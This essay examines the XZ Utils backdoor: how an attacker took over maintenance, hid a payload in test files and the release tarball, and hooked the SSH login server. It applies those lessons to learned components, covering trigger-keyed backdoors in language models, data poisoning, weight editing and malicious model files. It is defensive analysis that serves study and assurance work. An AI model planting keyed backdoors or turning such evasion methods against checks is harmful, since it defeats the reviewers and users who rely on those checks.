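# Lessons from the XZ Utils backdoor for assurance of learned components

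## Software supply chains, backdoors and learned components

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, was investigating why remote logins on his Debian Linux test machines had become slow. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a data-compression package present on most Linux systems, and found a backdoor in its two newest releases. A contributor who had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust had planted it, and it would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on other people's servers. Freund (2024) disclosed it on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, before most Linux distributions had adopted the bad versions.

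Companies now build on machine-learning models made by others, much as they build on libraries such as XZ. Someone could plant unwanted behaviour in a model, as someone did in XZ, and nobody can read a model the way a programmer reads source code. This raises the question of what evidence could justify the claim that a model contains no planted behaviour.

### From a maintainer to a running server

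A software supply chain is the sequence of people, organisations and machines through which code passes before it runs on a user's computer. "Upstream" is the project that writes a component, and "downstream" is everyone who builds it into something else. Upstream projects often have few maintainers. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, cite an estimate that 90% of modern applications contain open-source components, and some of the most widely used components depend on a single volunteer. XZ was such a project. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, point out that its users include the Linux kernel and the package installers of the main Linux families.

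The maintainer keeps the source code in a public repository, usually under Git, a system that records every change (a "commit") with its author, date and explanation. At this stage, people check the code by reading it. One packager on the Debian mailing list (2024) described a custom that commits ought to be small and focused, and that people feel free to question one that looks odd, even when the project's main developer wrote it. This is a real control in a busy project, but in a project with one maintainer it may depend on whether that person had time that week.

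When XZ's maintainer publishes a release, GitHub, which hosts XZ, automatically archives a snapshot of the repository. The maintainers also upload their own signed archives, called release tarballs. Many distributions build from these because the practice predates Git and because a tarball can include manual pages and set-up scripts that the maintainer has already generated, which saves work downstream (Malka 2025, *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*). A tarball can therefore differ greatly from the repository for legitimate reasons. In XZ 5.8.1, an ordinary release from 2025, the set-up script alone has 26,434 lines that are not in the repository, according to *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, an audit by the Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen published on Optimized by Otto.

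A distribution such as Debian or Fedora collects thousands of upstream projects into one operating system. At Debian, a packager downloads the tarball, adds build instructions and signs the result, and Debian's machines compile it into the binary package that users install. The packager's tools check upstream's signature, which proves that someone with a particular key signed the file. A checksum, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, can show that the packager's copy matches the one on upstream's site. Neither check compares the tarball with the repository, where reviewers had read the code. The packager on the Debian mailing list made that comparison by habit and had assumed that other packagers' tools did it for them, but at least some did not. As late as October 2025, the Optimized by Otto audit identified no system at Debian that confirms that upstream source packages come from upstream.

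For *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (2024), Vu, Dunlap and colleagues asked seven maintainers from five distributions how they dealt with malicious code. Most mentioned signing and reproducible builds, in which two parties compile the same source separately and should get bit-for-bit identical files. Comparing the files catches malicious code added by a build machine, but it gives no reason to trust the source. Only Wolfi, a young distribution whose parent company employs three of the researchers, actively scanned packages for malware. Some maintainers considered slow releases a defence, because a package passes through test versions of the distribution before it reaches the stable version, and somebody may notice a problem in that time.

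The last component is the OpenSSH server, which lets administrators log in to machines remotely. OpenSSH does not use XZ directly, but Debian and several other distributions modify it so that it can notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. Systemd's library depends on liblzma, the library inside XZ Utils. When the server starts, Linux's dynamic loader finds these libraries on disk and loads them into the server's process, which puts compression code inside the program that decides who may log in. OpenSSH's developers did not arrange this, and an administrator who installs the server probably does not know about it.

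### Backdoors and ordinary bugs

A backdoor is a deliberately planted mechanism that lets anyone who knows about it cause an effect that the system's users did not agree to. The trigger is the input or condition that activates the backdoor, and the payload is what it does once active. If a programmer writes the software for an electronic lock so that typing 4471 twice opens any door, the repeated code is the trigger and opening the door is the payload.

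An ordinary bug can do as much damage as a backdoor. Przymus and Durieux recall two accidental flaws: Heartbleed, in the OpenSSL encryption library, which affected millions of servers, and Log4Shell, in a Java logging library. A backdoor differs from these in being deliberate, but it may not be possible to tell this from the code alone, since a careful attacker can make a backdoor look like a careless mistake. Intent still matters for detection because whoever plants a backdoor tries to design it so that tests will miss it, which nobody does with an accidental bug.

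*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) formalizes the idea for systems built around language models. It defines a condition T on everything the system takes in: the current input, surrounding documents and tool descriptions, stored memory, and configuration. When T = 0, the system draws its actions from a benign probability distribution, and when T = 1, it draws them from a malicious one. The attacker wants the payload to succeed when T = 1, the system to perform normally when T = 0, and T to equal 1 by accident as rarely as possible. Ordinary use will rarely expose a backdoor that meets all three goals.

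Matsuoka also distinguishes the implant from the trigger, because a trigger may do nothing in a system that lacks the implant. A defender who intercepts a suspicious phrase therefore does not yet know which models, if any, respond to it.

### From collected data to a product

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them.

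In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes how a large language model is usually developed and deployed. Developers collect text, mostly from the internet, and pre-train the model on it, adjusting the weights until the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. Then they fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example answers. They may also use reinforcement learning to push the model towards answers that a separate scoring model, trained on people's comparisons between answers, rates highly. The developers then publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them and sell access through an interface. Other firms fine-tune the model again, connect it to databases and tools, and ship a product. NIST notes that different organisations often carry out different steps.

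Other people may handle a model between its developer and its user. Matsuoka's list of people who could plant something in a model includes those who make adapters (small add-on sets of weights), merge models, or quantize them (store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware). Each of them passes on a different model from the one they received.

| Stage | Software library | Language model |
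|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Source code, one commit at a time | Text in bulk, mostly from the web |
| Making the component | Compiling | Pre-training, then fine-tuning |
| What the maker publishes | Release tarball | Weights, or access through an interface |
| What others change | Patches and build settings | More fine-tuning, adapters, merging, quantization |
| Where it runs | Inside a program such as a login server | Inside a chatbot, search tool or agent |
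| Typical checks | Reading commits, signatures, rebuilding from source | Tests of behaviour, malware scans of the file |

The parallel with software holds for the organisations and the files, but learned components are much harder to inspect by reading. A programmer can quickly read a commit and ask why it is there. For a model with 520 billion weights, NIST cites an estimate that the most efficient use of computing power would require 11 trillion tokens of training text. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about sixty thousand years to read it all. The weights are even harder to inspect, because they have no comments or function names, and more reading time alone would not make them understandable. Outsiders can often rebuild a compiled program they distrust, but they usually cannot retrain a model, because they would need the training data and a great deal of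 computing power.

### Three ways to tamper with a model

A published model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and attackers can tamper with either, as Microsoft pointed out in February 2026 when it released research on finding backdoors.

**Malicious code in the model file** is the most familiar threat. Many model files use pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, and opening a pickle file can run any code its author put there. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) calls such formats code-based and contrasts them with data-based formats, which only describe the model, for instance in JSON. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has a restricted loading mode that accepts little beyond arrays of numbers and simple values. Hugging Face, a site that hosts more than 2.1 million models, scans every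 upload for malware and lists suspicious modules in pickle files. These precautions help, but Digregorio and colleagues found ways to run code through loading methods that their makers advertised as secure, and they warn that no file format guarantees safety.

An attack of this kind targets the computer that loads the model, and the model's answers may be exactly what its developer intended. Conversely, a file can pass every malware scan and still hold backdoored weights, because the weights contain no program for a scanner to recognise. For learned components, planted behaviour means behaviour, usually tied to a trigger, that someone deliberately put into a model through its data, training or weights, so the term excludes malware in the file.

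In **data poisoning**, an attacker adds or alters training examples to change what a model learns, without having to modify the model directly. To plant a backdoor, the attacker picks a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and gets examples that pair it with the desired response into the training data. The model learns this association as it would any other pattern. Once the model is in use, the attacker includes the phrase in an input to trigger the response. NIST, writing about models that classify or predict, observes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both some of the training data and some of the later inputs. Poisoned data can enter through the web or through fine-tuning, for which developers often gather examples and ratings from large numbers of people.

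Attackers can also plant behaviour by **changing the weights directly**. An attacker who controls the model can train a backdoor into it, or edit the weights of a finished model and republish it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the manipulation of pre-trained weights as a separate route from poisoned training data. A malicious adapter can change behaviour without modifying the original weights, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes. The term "model poisoning" has no settled definition. NIST uses it for attacks by someone who controls the model's parameters, while Microsoft uses it for any hidden behaviour that an attacker embeds in the weights during training, which would include behaviour planted through poisoned data.

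A backdoor planted through poisoned training examples leaves evidence in the dataset, where a search could in principle find it. Editing the weights directly leaves the dataset unchanged, so even a perfect audit of the training data would miss the backdoor. Examining the final weights would cover both routes, but no one knows what to look for.

Some attacks fit none of the three descriptions. A tampered-with tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, can change how dangerous strings reach the model without any change to the weights. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read, can make a model misbehave even if it has not been tampered with. Matsuoka separates prompt injection from backdoors in the weights because the two can do the same harm but require different forensic evidence and remedies.

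### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. NIST's glossary entry for *assurance case*, which takes its wording from an international standard, lists its parts as a top-level claim, systematic argumentation, the underlying evidence and explicit assumptions. Whoever writes the case breaks the top-level claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

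For a login server, the top-level claim might be that only people with valid credentials can get in. One supporting claim would be that the running program matches its source code, with a reproducible build as evidence. Another would be that the source code lets nobody else in, with code review and tests as evidence. The author might then have to assume that the libraries the server loads contain no malicious code. Setting this out shows readers where the argument is weak but does not strengthen it. The ISO/IEC standard for structuring such cases, *Systems and software engineering. Systems and software assurance. Assurance case*, requires that the parts exist and fit together, but expressly sets no requirement for the quality of their contents.

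An unknown planted fault is difficult for this sort of argument because the argument must show that the fault is absent, and the usual evidence for that is testing. Suppose testers try a model on three million inputs and see no misbehaviour. They can then say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in a million inputs of that sort would cause any. This is useful for accidental faults, since customers will send roughly the same sort of input. The figure is still correct if the worry is a backdoor, but it is of little use because the attacker chooses the input and will choose one that the testers were unlikely to try. Microsoft similarly calls testing for known behaviours "relatively straightforward" and names assurance against unknown manipulation as the more critical challenge.

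Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. NIST finds no comparable proofs for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and says that developers tend to adopt defences because they appear to work in practice. When neither tests nor proofs can support a claim, whoever writes the assurance case can satisfy the standard by stating an assumption, for example that the model's supplier is honest. XZ's users made the same assumption about one contributor, in most cases without writing it down.

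## How the XZ Utils backdoor was planted and what it did

The contributor whom XZ's users trusted used the name Jia Tan. Lins and colleagues say the name is presumably a pseudonym, and more than one person may have used it. On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan sent XZ's mailing list a patch containing a small file that sets how text editors format the project's code. A month later, Jia Tan sent a fix for a reproducible-build problem, and more patches followed. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a dated reconstruction of the campaign, says that these later patches seem fine even in retrospect.

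The same account's November 2021 change to libarchive, a library for reading archive files, looks worse because it replaced a function for printing text with a less secure variant. libarchive's maintainers merged the change without noticing anything odd. Lins and colleagues leave open whether it was related to XZ.

### Pressure on the maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone. He merged Jia Tan's first contribution in February 2022. On 22 April, someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained on the mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and said that his resources were too limited, and that Jia Tan had been helping him outside the mailing list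 and might get a bigger role.

The emails got harsher in June. Kumar wrote that "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer" and that Collin had lost interest. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems, among other things, limited what he could do. He added that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Within a week Kumar accused him of choking his own repository. Ens sympathized with Collin about his health and suggested in the same message that he hand over either the C version or the Java version to someone else. On 29 June Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

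Whoever ran the campaign probably invented Kumar and Ens. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked data. Przymus and Durieux count eight newcomers to the mailing list in this period, six of whom were active at no other time. But only two of the eight pressed Collin for more effort, and the researchers found no direct links between the accounts.

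It is unclear how much the pressure achieved. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that it worked, but Collin had already named Jia Tan as a likely helper in May, before the worst of the emails. The June campaign may only have hurried a decision he was leaning towards.

### Taking over the project

Collin gave up control gradually. By September 2022 Jia Tan was announcing the schedule for version 5.4.0. On 30 November Collin replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that forwarded to both of them, and a month later Jia Tan merged a batch of commits directly into the repository. The project moved to GitHub at about the same time. Przymus and Durieux write that Jia Tan created XZ's GitHub organisation in December, whereas in the timeline Jia Tan joined an existing one in October. Collin kept sole control of his own server, which held a second copy of the repository.

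Jia Tan took a little longer to gain control of releases. Collin built version 5.4.1 in January 2023. According to the timeline, Jia Tan built 5.4.2 in March, but Collin disputes this in the commit-by-commit review that Tukaani, XZ's umbrella project, published after the attack. He writes that he made and signed the tarball himself, although Jia Tan signed the Git tag that identifies the release. Jia Tan made the tarballs for 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, and Collin has since checked them and found nothing malicious. In January 2024 XZ's website moved to GitHub too, which gave Jia Tan control of its download page.

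Almost everything Jia Tan did in these years was ordinary maintenance. Przymus and Durieux studied 1,020 commits to XZ, along with GitHub activity and 307 mailing-list messages, and report that only eight commits were malicious. They also found that most of the lines Jia Tan changed were documentation and translations. Such work keeps a contributor visible without inviting close scrutiny. They put Jia Tan's involvement at 2.6 years, but the dates they give, 29 October 2021 to 28 March 2024, are about 2.4 years apart.

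The line counts probably overstate how much of this material Jia Tan wrote. Przymus and Durieux suspect machine translation, but Collin compared the translation files with those of the Translation Project, whose volunteers translate free software, and could explain the differences. Committing a volunteer's finished file can change hundreds of lines in a few minutes. Jia Tan also did real programming. In his review, Collin marks most of the commits simply "OK". He also mentions a large rework of the decompression code, which he had requested, and a test that led to the discovery of a bug.

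### The ifunc patches and Google's fuzzing service

The backdoor would later use a feature called ifunc (short for "indirect function") to start running. With ifunc, a library can contain several versions of the same function, for example a faster one for newer processors. When a program starts, the dynamic loader calls a small "resolver" inside the library, which picks the version to use. On 22 June 2023, someone called Hans Jansen sent patches that made XZ use ifunc for its checksum functions. Collin reworked them and Jia Tan merged them.

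The patches made XZ slightly faster. They also made code inside liblzma run very early, while the loader was still filling in the table of addresses that a program uses to call library functions, so a malicious resolver could change that table. Przymus and Durieux say it is still unclear whether Jansen's patches were a genuine improvement. The main evidence against Jansen came later. The account returned in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the backdoored release, and the timeline reports finding no other trace of Jansen online.

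Google's OSS-Fuzz service continually tests important open-source projects by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. In March 2023 a request to OSS-Fuzz changed XZ's primary contact from Collin's address to Jia Tan's. Collin approved the request and confirmed that Jia Tan was a co-maintainer.

On 7 July Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to disable ifunc when building XZ. A bot labelled the request "ready to merge" because Jia Tan was a listed contact for XZ and had contributed to the project before, and OSS-Fuzz accepted it soon afterwards. A Google engineer later explained that each project's developers decide which parts of the project OSS-Fuzz tests. Lins and colleagues show that the contact change in March had helped to get the July request accepted.

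Jia Tan gave a good reason. Fuzzing works best with sanitizers, checks that the compiler inserts to catch memory errors, and ifunc is incompatible with at least one of them. Collin himself changed XZ's build in October 2023 so that ifunc can't be combined with sanitizers.

Lins and colleagues think the July request helped the backdoor avoid detection. It may have, but only indirectly. The backdoor went into liblzma only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package, which OSS-Fuzz does not do, so the fuzzed copy would have been clean even with ifunc on. But with ifunc on, fuzzing might have found faults in the ifunc code that the attack depended on. Gentoo users reported crashes on the day version 5.6.0 came out, apparently because of a bug in that code rather than in the backdoor.

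### Eight commits and two releases

Accounts differ on when Jia Tan made the first malicious commit. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates the start of the attack proper to 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan committed two binary files containing the hidden code. Przymus and Durieux give 22 January.

The repository supports the earlier date. On 22 January Jia Tan added two test files for a new feature that helps XZ compress programs for RISC-V processors. *xz 5.6.1 "good" tests* (oogali, 2024) includes the log for one of these files, which lists further changes on 23 January and 9 March. Collin's review on Tukaani identifies a commit from that January as the first to prepare the backdoor. Collin also writes that his own remark about the files' dictionary size, a compression setting, gave Jia Tan a good excuse to update something in the backdoor code. This matches the description of the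 23 January change, "Use smaller dictionary size in RISC-V test files." When oogali decompressed the file, the result was neither a program nor text, so it is unclear what the file contributed.

The review marks two backdoor commits in January, one in February and five in March, for the total of eight that Przymus and Durieux report. It separately lists one more act of sabotage, a late February commit that put a stray full stop into one of XZ's build files. The build uses a small test program to check whether the system supports Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program give up access it does not need. The full stop stopped the test program from compiling, so the build always treated Landlock as missing. Landlock protected the xz command, not the library that the backdoor used, so the purpose of this change is still unclear.

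Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 on 24 February. Debian added it to "unstable", its version for developers, two days later. On 27 February Jia Tan began emailing a Fedora packager to get the release into Fedora 40.

The attackers may have been in a hurry. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library should stop linking to liblzma, which would have defeated the attack, and systemd merged the proposal on 5 March. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculates that the attackers knew about the change in advance, and systemd's developers had mentioned the idea twice in late January. Przymus and Durieux offer a different but compatible explanation, which is that new Red Hat and Debian releases were due that spring.

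The backdoor then malfunctioned, and from 4 March users of Red Hat's distributions saw errors in liblzma from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. On 8 March Jia Tan committed a supposed fix that served only as a distraction. The next day Jia Tan replaced the two binary files with new ones that contained a corrected backdoor. Jia Tan said the reason for the change was that the original files contained random data from a personal computer, whereas anyone could reproduce the new ones from a fixed seed. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day.

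Jansen asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1 on 25 March, other accounts with no history supported the request, and Debian adopted it on 27 March. On 28 March, the day Freund privately warned Debian, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to take the new version.

### From test files to the library

XZ's test directory had held strange binary files since long before Jia Tan arrived. Its README explained that people had made many of them by hand, byte by byte, so no better "source code" for them existed. Two new files among them attracted little attention. *bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz* contained a short disguised script, and *good-large_compressed.lzma* contained a longer script and the compiled backdoor.

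XZ's test script tries to decompress every file in the directory whose name fits a pattern, so it did use the new files in 5.6.0, although no test had been written specifically for them. Collin's review makes this point to correct Freund's disclosure, which said that no test in that release used the files. People have often repeated Freund's claim as a clue that reviewers missed. One of the March commits added a specific test for the corrupt file, which made the file look more like a normal part of the project.

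The files were harmless by themselves. The instructions for unpacking them were in *build-to-host.m4*, a support file used to generate XZ's set-up script. Jia Tan put a modified copy of this file into the tarballs but never into the repository. This was not suspicious, because tarballs routinely contain such extra files. Jia Tan had also added the file's name to the list of files that Git should ignore, a change Collin considers correct because the build tools create the file automatically. *The xz attack shell script* (2024), a line-by-line analysis of the build stages, compares the standard file with the modified one. Jia Tan had raised the modified file's version number from 3 to 30, updated the copyright year and added some obscure lines that do not look out of place in such a file.

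When a distribution built its package from the tarball, the following happened:

1. The modified support file searched the source code for a file containing four hash signs, five letters or digits, and four more hash signs. Only the "corrupt" test file matched, so its name did not have to appear in the script.
2. The build swapped a few characters in that file, such as tabs with spaces and underscores with hyphens. This undid the corruption. It then decompressed the result, which was a short script, and ran it.
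3. The short script decompressed the second test file. It threw away 1,024 bytes, kept 2,048, threw away another 1,024, and so on, then reversed a simple substitution cipher on part of what remained and decompressed it again. This produced a much longer script.
4. The longer script checked whether it was in the right kind of build. If so, it inserted lines in scattered places in the Makefile, the file of instructions for compiling the library.
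5. During compilation, those lines unpacked the hidden code once more and linked the compiled backdoor into liblzma.

In step 4, the script stopped unless the target was Linux on a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, the build used the GCC compiler and the GNU linker, and ifunc was enabled. It also required signs of a Debian or RPM package build, so a programmer who downloaded the tarball and compiled it outside a package build would have got a clean library. Freund suspects the package-build requirement was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

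Version 5.6.1 added code to the script that searched the test files for a pair of special markers and ran whatever it found between them. This suggests long-term plans, because Jia Tan could have changed the attack later by adding a new test file, without having to invent another reason for replacing old ones.

### Inside the login server

The distribution now had a backdoored liblzma, which the OpenSSH server loads indirectly, as described earlier. When the server starts, the loader calls liblzma's ifunc resolvers, which call the backdoor. Freund found that the backdoor stayed inactive unless the program's path was */usr/sbin/sshd*, a language setting was present and certain debugging settings were absent. The variable TERM, which terminal sessions normally set, also had to be missing, so an engineer who started the server by hand from a terminal would have seen nothing unusual. The backdoor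 also seemed to detect some debuggers.

If the environment met its conditions, the backdoor targeted a single entry in the server's table of addresses. Distributions protect this table by having the loader look up every address at startup and then make the table read-only, so that an attacker who exploits a bug later cannot alter it. This did not stop the backdoor, because ifunc resolvers run before the table becomes read-only. Looking up every address at startup even helped the attackers, because it guaranteed that the resolvers would run in time. The build script added the linker option for early lookup to liblzma if it was missing.

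The loader processes liblzma before it has loaded some of the other libraries, so the address the backdoor needed did not exist yet. The backdoor therefore installed an audit hook, which makes the loader report each address it looks up. When the loader looked up the function RSA_public_decrypt, the backdoor wrote the address of its own function into the table and removed the hook.

When someone tries to log in with an RSA key, a common type of cryptographic key, the server calls RSA_public_decrypt to check the person's signature. The client sends its public key as part of the attempt. A large part of that key is the modulus, a number hundreds of bytes long that the client can choose freely. The replacement function looked in the modulus for a hidden command. If it found a valid one, it ran it with the server's full administrative rights, before the server had decided whether to let the client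 in. Przymus and Durieux describe a second option that let the attacker log in with any password.

The backdoor accepted only commands signed with one particular private key for Ed448, a digital signature scheme. It contained only the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them, so anyone can take the backdoor apart and learn exactly how it works without being able to use it. For every other login attempt, the function appears to have passed the call to the genuine code, so legitimate users could still log in, about half a second late on Freund's machine.

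In the terms used earlier, the signed command is the trigger and running that command is the payload. The trigger is keyed, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it, so no defender could have written a test that set off the backdoor. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

### Which checks it passed, and which it avoided

Some reviews and tests examined parts of the XZ backdoor, but others never covered it, and Jia Tan switched off two of these checks. People often say that the backdoor survived review and testing, which wrongly suggests that all the checks examined it and missed it.

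| Check | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collin's review of Jia Tan's commits | Passed | The visible changes were mostly correct, and the binary files were unreadable |
| XZ's decompression tests | Passed | They only test how a file decompresses |
| Signature on the tarball | Passed | Jia Tan had the right to sign releases |
| Debian's move from "unstable" to "testing" | Passed | 5.6.0 entered "testing" on 5 March, before anyone had found the backdoor |
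| Reading the build script in the repository | Bypassed | The modified file was only in the tarball |
| OpenSSH's own review and tests | Bypassed | Nobody had changed OpenSSH's code |
| Read-only address table | Bypassed | The backdoor acted before the loader locked it |
| Debugging and manual runs | Partly bypassed | The backdoor stayed inactive under many of these conditions |
| Fuzzing with ifunc on | Switched off | OSS-Fuzz accepted Jia Tan's request |
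| Landlock in some builds | Switched off | A stray full stop broke the test for it |
| Valgrind | Raised an alarm | Jia Tan explained the errors away, then repaired the backdoor |

When something malicious passes a check, the check is too weak. Collin looked at the RISC-V test files closely enough to comment on their dictionary size but had no way of seeing what they were for. More careful reading of the same kind would not have helped much. The signatures worked as they should and were genuine, since Jia Tan created and signed both backdoored tarballs, according to Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, Collin's statement on the incident.

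A check can be bypassed even if it works well. Collin stated that the code for triggering the hidden files was never in the Git repository, so we can't judge how well people read the repository from the fact that nobody found the code there. In the assurance case for a login server sketched earlier, the claim that the program matches its source code would therefore have to refer to the source code that people reviewed.

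Jia Tan could switch off checks in OSS-Fuzz because it let a project's own maintainers decide what it should test. That arrangement is sensible as long as the maintainers are honest, but here it let the person whose code was being tested change the tests. When developers have that control, a list of passed tests is weaker evidence than it appears, and readers can't tell this from the list unless someone also records who could change the tests and when they did.

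A check that Collin ran on an earlier release might have exposed the attack if someone had repeated it. Before the release of 5.4.5 in 2023, he noticed that the tarball recorded the wrong file owners and permissions. Jia Tan had most likely typed a slightly wrong command but would not admit it, even though doing so would have ended the questions. Collin therefore built his own tarball, compared it with Jia Tan's, found no other differences that mattered and let the release go ahead. If someone had done the same with 5.6.0, their tarball would probably have contained the standard *build-to-host.m4*, and the comparison would have revealed Jia Tan's additions.

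### Who was behind the name

As of late 2026, nobody has publicly identified the person or people behind Jia Tan. Collin's statement on Tukaani still named no one in August 2026. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts when the news broke but reinstated Collin's on 2 April 2024. According to the timeline, there was no indication that Collin had acted in bad faith. Freund considered whether someone had broken into an innocent Jia Tan's computer, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists over several weeks.

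Much of the early detective work relied on the time zone that Git records with every commit. Jia Tan's commits usually show UTC+8, which covers China and several other countries, but some show UTC+2 or UTC+3. Alejandro Colomar, a Linux developer, suspected that these came from trips to an intelligence agency for "some special work". In the email thread *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Joey Hess (2024) objected that Collin had processed many of these commits himself, and that Collin's own commits carry the same two time zones. Two days later, in the same thread, Colomar (2024) wrote that he had made a mistake in his analysis, and that the recent UTC+2 dates seemed to come from Jia Tan reapplying Collin's commits with an option that copies the original date.

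Collin's review gives similarly ordinary explanations. In one case that was supposedly suspicious, Jia Tan had put a commit in Collin's name because Collin had done much of the work and the two had agreed on it. The UTC+8 dates are not strong evidence either, since anyone can set a computer to any time zone. More than two years of patient work and a carefully hidden backdoor suggest a group with money and time, possibly a government, but do not show which one. It is also unknown whether the people who wrote as Jia Tan also wrote as Kumar, Ens and Jansen.

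## How the XZ backdoor was found, and how much was luck

In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), Freund says he measured the half-second login delay only after noticing that a computer was busy when it should have been idle. He calls the usual account, that the discovery began with the slow login, a myth.

Freund works on PostgreSQL, an open-source database, and was checking whether a new feature slowed it down. Other programs could hide a difference that small, so he had kept background activity to a minimum, without even a graphical interface running. He had also turned off the processor's automatic speed boost to get more consistent timings. Processor use still jumped occasionally for half a second or more because of sshd, the OpenSSH server. Bots constantly try to log in to machines on the internet, but they were making no more attempts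 than usual. Commenting on the news site LWN as andresfreund (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, he wrote that sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed immediately because the usernames were wrong.

He ran a profiler, a tool that shows which functions a program spends its time in. Most of the time was spent in liblzma, but the profiler couldn't name the functions, even though he had installed the files that normally supply the names. He then remembered that Valgrind, a memory checker, had given an odd warning a few weeks earlier.

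### Tracing the delay

Freund timed a login under a username that did not exist. It took 0.299 seconds with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one. The client program used 0.202 seconds of processor time in both cases, so the extra half-second came from the server.

When he started the server by hand, the delay disappeared, because the backdoor stayed inactive in a normal terminal session. He found that the delay returned if he cleared all the environment variables and set only the language. He could also check quickly for the backdoor without logging in, because sshd took about half a second to print its help text with the backdoor active and about a hundredth of a second without it.

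He then used a feature of Intel processors that records the path a program takes through its code. By comparing runs with the backdoor active and inactive, he found where they diverged and used a debugger to stop the program just before that point. The slow step was code that parsed symbol tables in memory. These tables list the names and addresses of a program's functions, and the backdoor needed them to find the functions it targeted. Its developers had also disguised the names it searched for by storing them in a tree, but SANS Internet Storm Center considered lookups in that tree too fast to cause the delay alone.

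When Freund rebuilt the library, the backdoor sometimes vanished from one build and reappeared in the next, partly because its build code failed when too many compilation steps ran at once. He also saw the build system compile the same file several times and replace it with different content. One object file (a piece of compiled code) had grown by roughly 50 kilobytes. Compilers normally produce the same output from the same source, so by then he knew something was badly wrong.

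Freund still thought the problem was Debian's, because he couldn't reproduce it with the code in XZ's Git repository, and he sent Debian's security team a preliminary report. He realised that it came from upstream only when he found the malicious code in the release tarballs. He did not report the bug to XZ, because someone there appeared to be involved. Florian Weimer extracted the injected code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to help people check their machines. Freund published both with his disclosure, in which he stressed that he was not a security researcher.

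### The Valgrind errors

As Freund recalls on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, PostgreSQL's automated tests began to fail under Valgrind on about 27 February, the day after XZ 5.6.0 entered Debian "unstable" and a month before he found the cause. He started to investigate but could not work through the obfuscated build code in the time he had. He suppressed the warning and hoped that the next version would fix it.

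Fedora's developers got further. On 4 March, Scott (2024) reported in *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* that about 130 of roughly 1,000 tests for PCP, a performance-monitoring toolkit, had started failing over the weekend. Richard Jones, who worked on Fedora's XZ package, ran Valgrind on some of XZ's own tests and saw no errors. Later that day he reproduced the problem with a one-line program that only linked to liblzma. Valgrind counted 112 errors, all from code writing to memory it should not have touched. Freund later explained that the backdoor had expected a different memory layout.

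Jones turned off ifunc, the feature the backdoor used to start, and the errors stopped. Jones (2024) told other Fedora developers that "we're still not quite sure what is going on here" and called the change a temporary fix. The malicious build script needed ifunc, so he had probably removed the backdoor from Fedora's package by accident.

In the false fix of 8 March, Jia Tan blamed the errors on the GCC compiler and ifunc. This was believable because GCC did have a bug involving ifunc, which James (2024) had reported on 26 February in *xz-utils segfaults when built with -fprofile-generate*. James had also thanked Jia Tan for producing a smaller example of the bug. Collin also describes that bug as real in his review for Tukaani. On 9 March Jones wrote in Scott's thread that the false fix had solved the problem. The report closed about two hours later, when version 5.6.1 reached Fedora's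 development version. The errors were gone because Jia Tan had replaced the test files that contained the backdoor.

After the disclosure, the developer Mark Wielaard looked up the false fix and wrote in Scott's thread that it sounded "somewhat plausible". In hindsight he saw no good reason for such an error to appear only under Valgrind. But Valgrind sometimes mishandles ifunc, and he doubted he would have been suspicious at the time.

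Scott and Jones publicly reported how the backdoor malfunctioned, as developers are supposed to do, but their report helped the attacker. It included an example that anyone could run and gave Jia Tan an excuse for a new release. Jia Tan shipped a repaired backdoor five days later. Reporting strange behaviour to a component's maintainer only works if the maintainer is honest, which is why Freund's decision not to contact XZ mattered.

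### Incidental and designed detection

Incidental detection happens when someone who was not looking for a backdoor notices a side effect that leads to its discovery. In designed detection, a check set up to catch a particular kind of tampering catches it.

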